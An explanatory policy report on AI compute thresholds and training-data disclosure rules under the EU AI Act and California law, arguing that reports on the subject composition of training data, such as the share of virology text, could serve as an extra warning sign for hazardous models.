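# Reporting what AI models are trained on as a warning sign alongside compute thresholds

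## What compute thresholds measure and what they leave out

A compute threshold is a legal rule that places duties on an AI model's developer once the model's training has used more than a set amount of computation. The European Union and California both have one, and regulators use it to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The threshold measures how much arithmetic went into training but not the subject matter, so a model trained on nineteenth-century novels and one trained on virology papers can have the same figure. In 2024, two groups of researchers argued that regulators should look at training data as well. If developers reported how their data divides among subjects, a regulator could notice a model trained on an unusual amount of text from a hazardous domain. A hazardous domain is a defined subject area, such as parts of virology, whose knowledge could help someone cause mass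 harm.

### Counting the work of training

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Most of its knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Software cuts the text into tokens, usually words or parts of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Researchers call the average error the loss.

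All of this is arithmetic, and the unit for counting it is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Developers usually estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

To predict one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. This rule ignores some smaller terms, and for models that use only part of the network for each token, only the active parameters count. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) lists an estimate of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Meta's Llama-3-70B, which matches the rule's result for 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens.

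The four hypothetical models in the table illustrate the differences between compute and content. Domain share is the percentage of all training tokens that belong to one hazardous domain. Domain tokens are the number of tokens from that domain, counting repeats.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Domain share | Domain tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 billion | 8 trillion | 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.05% | 4 billion |
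| B | 8 billion | 8 trillion | 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 1% | 80 billion |
| C | 2 billion | 100 billion | 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP | 4% | 4 billion |
| D | 800 billion | 40 trillion | 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.05% | 20 billion |

For A and B, the calculation is 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^12), which equals 3.84 × 10^23. The other two are calculated the same way.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, training C in a week would take six or seven chips, A or B about two thousand, and D about a million. Real training runs fall short of the rated speed, so they would need more chips. Heim and Koessler also estimate a cost of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, based on what they call a rather optimistic rental price. At that price, the computing bill would be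 under $1,000 for C, roughly $270,000 for A or B, and about $130 million for D. A hobbyist could therefore afford to train C, which has as many domain tokens as A.

### Why regulators chose compute

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the European New School of Digital Studies, make a detailed case for compute thresholds, much of it practical. A developer planning an expensive training run knows the size of its model and dataset, so it can estimate the compute before training starts, when a regulator can still ask for precautions such as better security. A cloud provider can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold would not apply to universities and small firms.

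The argument also depends on compute being related to a model's potential for harm. The evidence comes from scaling laws, the empirical finding that loss falls predictably as compute rises. Lower loss tends to go with greater general capability, and more capable models can do more harm if misused. Heim and Koessler argue that this connection also makes the threshold hard to dodge, because a developer that uses the same methods but cuts compute to stay under the line ends up with a weaker model. A threshold based on benchmark scores would be easier to dodge, since a developer can lower a score without making the model any less capable.

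Each link in that chain is imprecise. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, reports that early versions of the models leading up to GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication. Performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, although loss had been improving all along. The link from capability to harm is even looser, because harm also depends on who wants to cause it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept all this and call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They want it used only as an initial filter that triggers notification and testing, with the test results determining which safety measures a model needs. Much of the criticism of compute thresholds is aimed at a stronger claim than theirs.

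### The thresholds in force

Article 51 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and it classes models with those capabilities as posing systemic risk. The provider of a model classed this way must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model on other grounds, including the quality and quantity of its training data.

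A lower figure helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission's working paper suggested 10^22 FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final texts by the law firm Orrick. The final guidelines of July 2025 raised this to 10^23 FLOP as an indicative criterion.

In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, with a lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. States have since passed their own laws. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, uses 10^26, and according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois also have laws on the most powerful models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft federal bill from June that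 would override state AI laws for three years.

France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its compute threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission had not committed to an update, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to deal with problems such as missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* explains, and enforcement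 of the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August. The Commission can change the compute threshold on its own, through a delegated act, so anyone applying the threshold should check for one first.

D is well above both the European and the Californian thresholds. A and B, at 3.8 × 10^23, are general-purpose models under the EU guidelines but fall below the systemic-risk threshold by a factor of 26. C falls below it by a factor of more than 8,000 and is also under the lower threshold for general-purpose models. Raising the systemic-risk threshold would leave all three small models even further below it. One argument for lowering it is that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reached frontier capability with less compute, as an official quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons pointed out. But the same official noted that large numbers of models were probably already over the threshold,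 which is a reason to raise it.

### What the count misses

When the EU drafted its Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of all training compute, and more of it reliably meant a better model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued in a 2025 post written jointly with policy writers at Google DeepMind that this relationship has been breaking down. (Google DeepMind has a stake in the matter, since it trains models of the size that the thresholds cover.)

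The biggest change came from the later stages of training. Reasoning training teaches a pretrained model to work through problems step by step. OpenAI's o1, which the post takes to be GPT-4o with this extra stage, scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, up from 50%. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used for pretraining, though some of the gain came from letting the model think longer when answering. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators not to count later training stages because fine-tuning usually added only about 1%, but that advice is now outdated. The EU's rules do count these stages, but this hardly helps when a tenth more compute can improve a model this much.

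Another problem is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". Regulators typically count only the student's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Synthetic data is similar in that one model writes the text on which another trains. Generating this data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of the pretraining budget. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, although the Biden order did not. After training, a developer can also improve a model's results by giving it tools such as web search or a coding environment, without using any more training compute.

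Compute thresholds also leave out the quality of the training data. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from Cohere, which sells AI models, cites research showing that removing duplicates and weak material from a dataset improves a model without extra compute. It also points out that Falcon 180B performs worse than Llama-3 8B, which has less than a twentieth of the parameters. This comparison is less damaging to compute thresholds than it looks, because the gap in compute is only about fivefold. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb comes to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, against the 3.8 × 10^24 that Gupta and colleagues list for Falcon. A year of progress in methods explains at least part of how the smaller model overcame that gap.

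Gupta and colleagues focus more on specialised models. Their main example comes from image segmentation, which means dividing a picture into the objects it contains. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a standard test, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. Image segmentation is very different from virology, and the two models differ in design as well as in data, so the result shows only that a small, specialised model can beat a large general one at a narrow task. As a thought experiment for the opposite case, they suggest that a model with trillions of parameters trained only on Shakespeare may never be able to reason about chemical weapons.

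A report on data composition would cover only part of this list. It would cover specialised data directly, and could cover synthetic data if developers classify machine-written text by subject like any other text. It would miss tools entirely, along with most of what reasoning training adds, since that stage improves how a model uses knowledge more than it supplies new facts. The regulator would still have to test the finished model for these. Despite its criticisms, Epoch AI concludes that frontier capabilities will probably keep appearing where developers use the most compute, and that the compute count remains useful for deciding which models to examine. The count is least useful below the frontier, for models like B and C.

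### Equal compute, different knowledge

A and B took the same amount of compute to train, so they would fall on the same side of any compute threshold. But B was trained on 80 billion tokens from the hazardous domain, twenty times as many as A, because its developer chose a different data mixture (the proportions of each kind of data used in training).

B's advantage would barely show in its overall loss, which is an average over all kinds of text, because a narrow field makes up very little of that text. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer tests both models on ordinary text in which one token in 2,000 comes from the domain. Both models have an average loss of around 2, but B's loss on the domain tokens is 0.5 lower than A's. This lowers B's overall loss by 0.5 ÷ 2,000, or 0.00025, which is about a hundredth of one percent of the total. B also had 76 billion fewer tokens of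 everything else, a cut of about 1%, which may have made it very slightly worse on other subjects and could cancel the difference. Two models with the same compute and practically the same loss can therefore differ a great deal in one field. A test on virology text alone would expose the gap, but someone would need a reason to run it on an 8-billion-parameter model that no threshold has flagged.

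Heim and Koessler come close to this point when they compare alternative metrics. They observe that developers tend to balance model size against the amount of data, so compute gives a fair idea of how much data a model was trained on but not of how good that data was. In a first-pass rating of eleven metrics, they score the amount and quality of training data "medium" for correlation with risk, the same as compute. Data scores lower than compute on ease of measurement, and somewhat lower on resistance to circumvention and on outside verification. They do not rate subject composition separately.

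### Reporting composition as a second signal

In *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) recommend mandatory data reporting, one of about fifteen mechanisms in the paper. They reason that a model's dangerous knowledge comes from its data, whereas compute limits restrict a resource and evaluations come only after training. Developers and data vendors would disclose their pretraining and later training datasets to a government auditor through a secure platform. The reports, which would not be public, would cover the size, sources and composition of the data, the methods for filtering it, and any significant changes in practice. As far as the three knew, nobody had proposed such reporting before.

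Hausenloy and colleagues would apply the duty only above a threshold for frontier training, to spare smaller companies. This seriously limits its use for catching risks from small specialised models. With a threshold anywhere near the current ones, the developer of D would have to file a report, but the developers of A, B and C would not, even though the compute figures for B and C are the most misleading. Composition reports would then add detail about models that regulators already watch. For composition to work as a separate signal, the duty has to start at a much lower threshold, and the report has to be cheap enough for a small developer to produce.

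Gupta and colleagues take a looser approach, proposing standard documentation for datasets that builds on existing formats such as datasheets and provenance cards, which record what a dataset contains and where it came from. They add that developers could apply a shared classification of "risky information" to each dataset, as a first approximation of what a model trained on it might be able to do. Neither paper proposes reporting a percentage for each subject. A table of domain shares, with hazardous domains listed separately, is narrower than either proposal and easier to put into a rule because it produces a number.

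A requirement of this kind must be informative, verifiable and commercially acceptable. It is informative only if B's higher domain share goes with more dangerous capability than A's, reliably enough that a regulator learns something it could not learn more easily by testing both models on virology questions. Verification is harder than for compute, which leaves traces in data centres and rental bills. A dataset fits on hard drives, and a developer who wants a low number could classify virology papers as general biology. Developers also treat their data mixtures as trade secrets, and they will resist far more strongly if a rule reveals the mixture to competitors than if it requires only a few percentages in confidence.

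## What existing laws require developers to disclose about training data

The EU AI Act and California's Assembly Bill 2013 already require developers to publish information about their training data, but neither requires them to report what share of the data comes from a given domain. The EU's disclosure form is more detailed, and regulators can also request a confidential file. California's law is vaguer, but it has no compute threshold, so it covers small models that the EU rules don't.

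### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires the provider of any general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The summary must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). New models have needed a summary since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

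According to the Commission's notice, one main purpose of the summary is to help copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work. The Commission also wants to support data protection, help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data was, help academics study models, and make markets more competitive. The research aim comes closest to safety, since it includes evaluating "the potential risks and harms associated with the data used". But none of these aims is to identify models with dangerous capabilities, and the questions on the form reflect that. A newspaper checking whether a developer scraped its website doesn't need to know what percentage of the rest of the data is about virology.

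The form starts with general information. The provider ticks each kind of data, or modality, that it used, and picks a size band for each:

| Modality | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | over 1 billion |
| Audio | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | over 1 million hours |
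| Video | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | over 1 million hours |

The top of the middle band for text is 10,000 times its bottom. The form also has an "other" row without bands, where the provider names the modality and gives an approximate size. All sizes are measured after cleaning and before training, so a text that the model sees four times appears to count once. Domain tokens include repeats, so even exact sizes on this form could understate them.

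The provider then describes the types of content in general terms. For text, the Commission's examples include fiction, press publications, legal documents, social media comments, source code and scientific text, which is the example closest to virology.

The second part of the form lists the data sources. The detail required varies a great deal by source and is greatest for public datasets, which are collections that someone else compiled and anyone can download for free. They include snapshots of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The provider must name and link to every "large" public dataset, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data it used for the same modality. It may not split a dataset to get below 3%. Smaller datasets need only a general description.

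For data that the provider's own crawlers collected from the web, the provider must name the crawlers, describe how they behaved and what kinds of site they visited, and list the top 10% of domain names (website addresses such as example.com) by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. The law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* points out that the Commission did not specify whether to measure content by file size, tokens or something else.

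The remaining sources get much less:

- **Licensed data:** whether the provider has licensing agreements with rights holders, and for which modalities.
- **Other private datasets:** their names if these are already publicly known, and otherwise a general description.
- **User data:** whether the provider trained on conversations with its model or on data from its other services, and which services those were.
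- **Synthetic data:** whether the provider trained on AI-generated data, in which modalities, and which models produced it.

Another field covers any other data, such as books the provider digitised itself. The last part of the form covers respecting copyright opt-outs and removing illegal content. The Commission specifically excludes from this part "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model". A developer that deliberately added virology papers to make its model better at virology therefore has no required field for reporting that decision.

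Under paragraph 22 of the notice, the template "does not require disclosure of the exact mix and composition of data sources", partly because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets. Even a full breakdown by source would not show what share of the data covers each subject, because a single source can cover every subject. Someone who learned that 60% of a model's text came from Common Crawl, for example, would still not know how much of the text was about virology.

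### Filling in the template for A, B and C

Suppose the hazardous domain is virology. Each developer licenses its virology papers from a scientific publisher and takes the rest of its text from Common Crawl. C's developer would probably not have to file a summary at all, for reasons explained below, but suppose that it does so anyway. The main entries would look like this:

| Field | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
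| Text size | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens |
| Types of content | Web pages, scientific text | Web pages, scientific text | Web pages, scientific text |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | Common Crawl |
| Licensed data | Yes, text | Yes, text | Yes, text |
| Domain share (not on the form) | 0.05% | 1% | 4% |

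The three summaries are the same, although B has twenty times as many domain tokens as A, and C has an eightieth as much text as either. The Commission lets a provider use a single summary for several models when the contents would be identical, so a company that had trained both A and B could publish one document for both. Only D's summary would differ, because its 40 trillion tokens put it in the highest band.

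The result can change if the virology papers came from somewhere else. Suppose they were in one public dataset that contained nothing else. The developer would have to name that dataset if it passed the 3% line, which depends on how much of the model's other text was also public:

dataset's share of public text = domain share ÷ fraction of all training text that came from public datasets

B would have to name its virology dataset only if public datasets supplied less than a third of the training text, because only then would 1% of all the text be more than 3% of the public part. A developer that relied heavily on Common Crawl would get well over a third of its text from public datasets, so it could leave the virology dataset unnamed. A would have to name its dataset only if public datasets supplied less than 1.7% of the text. C would always have to name its dataset, since 4% of all the text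 is at least 4% of the public part. The rule therefore works best for small models with very concentrated data.

These figures assume that the model saw each text once. If B's developer had 20 billion tokens of virology and used them four times, the dataset would be only about 0.25% of the text before training. The developer would not have to name it unless public datasets supplied less than about a twelfth of the total. The developer could also gather its papers from a dozen small datasets, since the ban on splitting applies to a single dataset. Or it could search Common Crawl for virology pages and train on those. Under the Commission's instructions, filtering a collection does not create a new dataset, so the developer would name only Common Crawl on the form. It would still have to indicate in general terms how it selected the pages, and a careful reader might learn something from that.

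If the developer scraped the papers itself, the list of domain names is the best clue. Suppose B's 80 billion tokens came from ten journal websites, 8 billion from each. At most 1,000 sites could each supply that much of an 8-trillion-token dataset, so all ten would rank near the top. But if A's developer took 400 million tokens from each of the same journals, they would probably be on A's list too, because most websites are far smaller. The provider lists names without sizes, so a reader could not tell the two models apart. If the developer got the same pages through Common Crawl, the journals would not be on the list at all, because Common Crawl counts as a public dataset.

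Gene sequences might appear in the "other" row, the only part of the form that would give a separate approximate size for a concentrated source. However, a DNA sequence is usually stored as a string of letters, so a developer could argue that it is text. The template has no definition that would settle this.

Synthetic data is even harder to identify from the summary. If a larger model had written B's 80 billion tokens of virology, the summary would list that model but not show that the data was about virology. So a summary that lists a specialised dataset, a group of virology journals or gene sequences is a good reason to question the developer, but a summary that lists none of these is weak evidence that the model was trained on little hazardous data.

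### Models that do not have to file

Only general-purpose AI models need a public summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A model below that threshold still counts if it can do a wide range of tasks well, and a model above it does not count if it can do only a narrow set.

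A and B meet both conditions. C's training compute is about 1/83 of the threshold, and C is unlikely to be versatile enough to count as an exception. The Commission's examples of models outside the rules include a text model that was trained with 10^22 FLOP, eight times as much as C, and cannot handle a wide range of tasks.

Biology models that learn from DNA or protein sequences and generate new ones are a larger gap. The guidelines give no example of such a model, but their closest example suggests it would be excluded. A model built only to simulate weather or physical systems is not general-purpose, even at 10^24 FLOP, because it cannot generate language, images or video and does only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Gene sequences are written in letters but are not language in this sense,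 so the duty would most likely not apply to a model that generates only gene sequences, however much compute its developer used.

A chatbot trained mainly on virology papers is harder to classify. It generates text, so with enough compute it would meet the basic test. Its developer could argue that it does only a narrow set of tasks, as the Commission accepts for a model that transcribes speech. That comparison is weak because a virology chatbot could probably also summarise, translate and explain. Still, the case for an exemption gets stronger as the model gets more specialised, and anyone looking for concentrated data would want the opposite.

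The Act also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A university could therefore train a virology model for its own research without publishing a summary of the training data.

A company can also stay outside the rules by modifying someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that retrains an existing model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For A, a third is 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. If someone downloaded A and trained it on another 76 billion tokens of virology, it would have been trained on the same 80 billion domain tokens as B. By the rule of thumb, this would take 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (76 × 10^9), or about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP. That is 1% of A's original compute and about 1/35 of the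 amount needed to trigger the duty. It would cost about $2,600 at the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed.

If the modifier crossed the one-third line, its summary would cover only the data used for the modification. This would reveal much more than B's summary, because the virology would not be mixed with trillions of tokens of ordinary text. A's own developer would have to update its summary after extra training of this kind if the new data changed the contents, normally every six months but sooner for a significant change. WilmerHale notes that the Commission has not defined how much extra training requires an update.

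### The confidential file

The AI Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation, which the AI Office and national authorities can request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the type and origin of the data, how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned it, the number of data points, and "their scope and main characteristics". The last phrase could cover a breakdown by subject, but providers can satisfy it with much less.

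The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides most of the practical detail on these requirements. The code is voluntary, and providers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its Model Documentation Form calls for more precise figures than the public summary of training data, which uses ranges. Providers give the AI Office their training data size and training compute to two significant figures, and give national authorities rougher numbers.

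These figures distinguish C from A and B, but A and B would have identical entries. The only field that could separate them is a description of the data's scope and main characteristics, with a recommended length of 200 words. The form mentions subject domains here, such as healthcare, science and law, but has no space for percentages, so the developers of A and B could both truthfully write "web pages and scientific literature".

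Another field covers methods for detecting unsuitable data sources, with illegal content, child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and unlawfully processed personal data given as examples. A developer that had removed virology papers for safety reasons could mention the removal there or under data curation, but the form has no prompt for it.

The larger problem is that providers keep the file and hand it over only when the AI Office asks. The AI Office has to state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and may ask only for items that are strictly necessary for its work at that time. It therefore never gets a full set of forms to search for unusual models. It needs a reason to ask about B before it can find out anything about B, and a warning sign is supposed to provide that reason.

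Once the AI Office has a reason, it can ask for more than the form contains. Companies that sign the code agree to supply additional information the AI Office needs for its tasks. The Office could ask B's developer what percentage of the training tokens came from virology text, and the answer would be confidential under Article 78. However, the developer may never have measured this.

Providers of open-source models do not have to keep the file if the model's licence is free and open, its parameters and design information are public, and it does not pose systemic risk. These providers still have to publish the summary. If A and B were open-source models, the summary might be the only document about their data that the law required.

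The Commission could make the file more informative without a new law. Article 53(6) lets it amend Annex XI through a delegated act in response to technological developments, so it could try to add a table of domain shares. A provider might object that concern about hazardous data is not a technological development. The amendment would also change only what the file contains. Article 53 itself sets the rule that providers supply the file on request, so automatic reporting would require amending the Act.

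### Data as a ground for designation

When a model passes the systemic-risk threshold, the provider must notify the Commission of the training compute and explain how it was estimated, but does not have to disclose the composition of the data. Providers who want to argue that their model is not among the most advanced are "strongly advised" to describe how they curated their data, among other details, so D's developer might volunteer some of this information.

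When the Commission uses *Article 51* to designate a model below the threshold, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. One is "the quality or size of the data set, for example measured through tokens". Others include the number of parameters, training compute, test results, number of users, and the type of inputs and outputs. The example of "biological sequences" in that last criterion is the closest the annex comes to mentioning a hazardous domain.

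The word "quality" could arguably cover subject matter. A dataset of 80 billion tokens of carefully selected virology papers is high-quality for anyone who wants a model that understands virology. However, *Recital 111* requires the European Commission to base its decision on an overall assessment of the criteria, and to conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. B has 8 billion parameters and is far from the frontier in most subjects. To designate it, the Commission would have to argue that expertise in one dangerous field is equivalent to the broad abilities of a frontier model, or that B's impact is equally large. The Commission could more easily use B's domain share as a reason to test it, and then base any designation on the test results.

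Designation also applies only to general-purpose AI models, so a model that generates only gene sequences would probably fall outside this power, even though the annex mentions biological sequences. That example is more relevant to a model that handles both ordinary language and gene sequences.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026, left these rules on data unchanged. An independent guide to the law, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists eleven changes, none of them to Articles 51 to 53 or Annexes XI to XIII. Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act has the same data requirements in Annex XI and the same criteria in Annex XIII as the original. The new law gave the AI Office powers to inspect premises and demand information, but as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains, these concern certain AI systems, such as products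 that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model.

The Commission can revise the public template separately, and said in 2025 that it might do so before enforcement began. The European Commission's page for the template has the version of 24 July 2025, and any newer version should appear there. A revision could in principle require developers to report what share of their training data covers hazardous subjects. It would have to fit recital 107 of the Act, which calls for a summary that is comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed and that protects trade secrets. That might allow a few broad percentages, but almost certainly not the full data mixture.

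### California's twelve topics

California's law has a simpler structure. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022 that are available to the public in California, whether free or paid. The documentation must include a high-level summary of the datasets, covering twelve topics:

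1. The sources or owners of the datasets.
2. How the datasets further the system's intended purpose.
3. The number of data points, which can be a general range.
4. The types of data points, meaning the types of labels for labelled data and the general characteristics of everything else.
5. Whether the data includes material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or is entirely in the public domain.
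6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets.
7. Whether they include personal information.
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information.
9. Whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the data, and why.
10. When the data was collected, and whether collection is still going on.
11. When the developer first used the datasets.
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data.

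The California bill's stated goal is to help consumers compare AI systems and decide how much confidence to have in them, according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). Like the EU's rules, the bill was not meant to find dangerous models. It also does not require developers to disclose what percentage of their training data covers each subject.

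The law's main advantage as a source of warnings is its broad scope. It has no minimum for compute or company size, so C's developer would have to publish a summary if it offered C to the public. So would the person who trained A on another 76 billion tokens of virology, as long as the extra training materially changed what the model could do. The law defines generative AI as covering content "such as text, images, video, and audio", which could include gene sequences. It exempts only systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and national security or defence systems available only to a federal agency. A developer could still avoid the disclosure requirement by not offering its model to the public.

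The first topic could also reveal more about licensed data than the EU template does. In the example where each developer bought its virology papers from a publisher, the EU summary shows only that the developer licensed some text. California requires the developer to give the sources or owners of its datasets, which could mean naming the publisher. The second topic would help with openly specialised models, because a company selling a virology assistant could hardly explain how its data serves that purpose without mentioning virology. But B's developer could describe its model as a general assistant and explain its data in similarly general terms.

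How much any of this reveals depends on what "high-level" means, which the law does not define, as the lawyer Warrington Parker notes in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*. The law also sets no bands for the number of data points, so a developer could choose a range even wider than the EU's middle band, and two developers could choose ranges that are impossible to compare. A and B could easily end up with identical summaries again, both listing the publisher as a source and scientific papers as a type of data, without showing that B had twenty times as many papers.

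Enforcement is also less certain than in the EU, because the law sets no penalties of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a state assembly committee's analysis identified California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely route for enforcement. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance. At the end of November 2026, the law's twelve topics were unchanged, and developers still had to publish their summaries while xAI appealed a court's refusal to block enforcement.

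## What developers have published so far

By early December 2026, developers had published about 80 training-data summaries under the EU AI Act. The summaries for the main models of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic contain a few words about science at most, and none mentions biology or gives a percentage for any subject. Some smaller, open projects have published much more, sometimes enough for an outsider to download the training text and measure how much of it is about virology.

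### The first five documents

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries in January 2026, five months after the duty took effect. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla. They used search engines and AI search tools, then checked model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports by hand. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summaries from any of them.

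An index of open-source models led them to more developers, and they ended up with four summaries. They added a fifth document, a "data summary card" for Microsoft's Phi-4, because it looked like the EU form, though Microsoft had not labelled it as one.

They graded the documents by breaking the form into 242 small checks, such as whether the provider gives a contact address. Each check earns 1, 0.5 or 0, weighted by the item's importance. Checks on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency score, and checks on accessibility and ease of understanding count towards a usefulness score.

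| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft's card was missing whole sections. Where the form requires a yes or no on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The gap between Phi-4 and the rest is far too large to be explained by scoring error. Smaller gaps are less reliable because one researcher scored the documents and a second reviewed the results with the first instead of scoring them independently.

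A high score means that the developer filled in the form well, but the form has no field for the subjects the data covered. Bria 3.2 scored high with little disclosure. Bria AI trained it only on licensed data, for which the form requires very little, and the scoring leaves out any check that does not apply. A company that trained a model entirely on licensed virology papers could get a similar score without mentioning virology.

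SpeakLeash used an optional comments field to report that Bielik's data drew on Polish and EU legal and administrative material, along with Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. The current form therefore lets developers describe the subjects their data covers but doesn't require it. SpeakLeash had an incentive to do so because its legal and administrative data is a selling point. A developer whose data included an unusual amount of virology might choose not to disclose it.

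### From five documents to eighty

The large companies were slow to follow. In March 2026, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* still described a complete lack of summaries from leading developers. By July, Maynard had collected summaries for eleven models from seven providers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*. Summaries from Anthropic, Mistral and xAI were still missing. Maynard attributed most of the absences to timing, since developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models.

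AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries five days after enforcement began in August. By early December, the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80 and included all three of the missing companies, with summaries for models such as Claude Opus 5, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.5. The lab had found only one Chinese provider in August, MiniMax, but has since added Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

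The number of summaries has grown faster than their quality. The lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries by then, and the best grades went to small or openly documented projects such as Pleias, Apertus and OpenLLM France. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI all got C or C+ for transparency and between D+ and C for usefulness.

The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks should have a summary but for which it found none. The count is preliminary and probably too high. One of the 46 is Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google names in its summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family. The lab objects to covering a whole family in one summary because this can hide differences in how a company trained each model. It also concedes that OpenAI may not have to publish a separate summary for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model is built on GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one.

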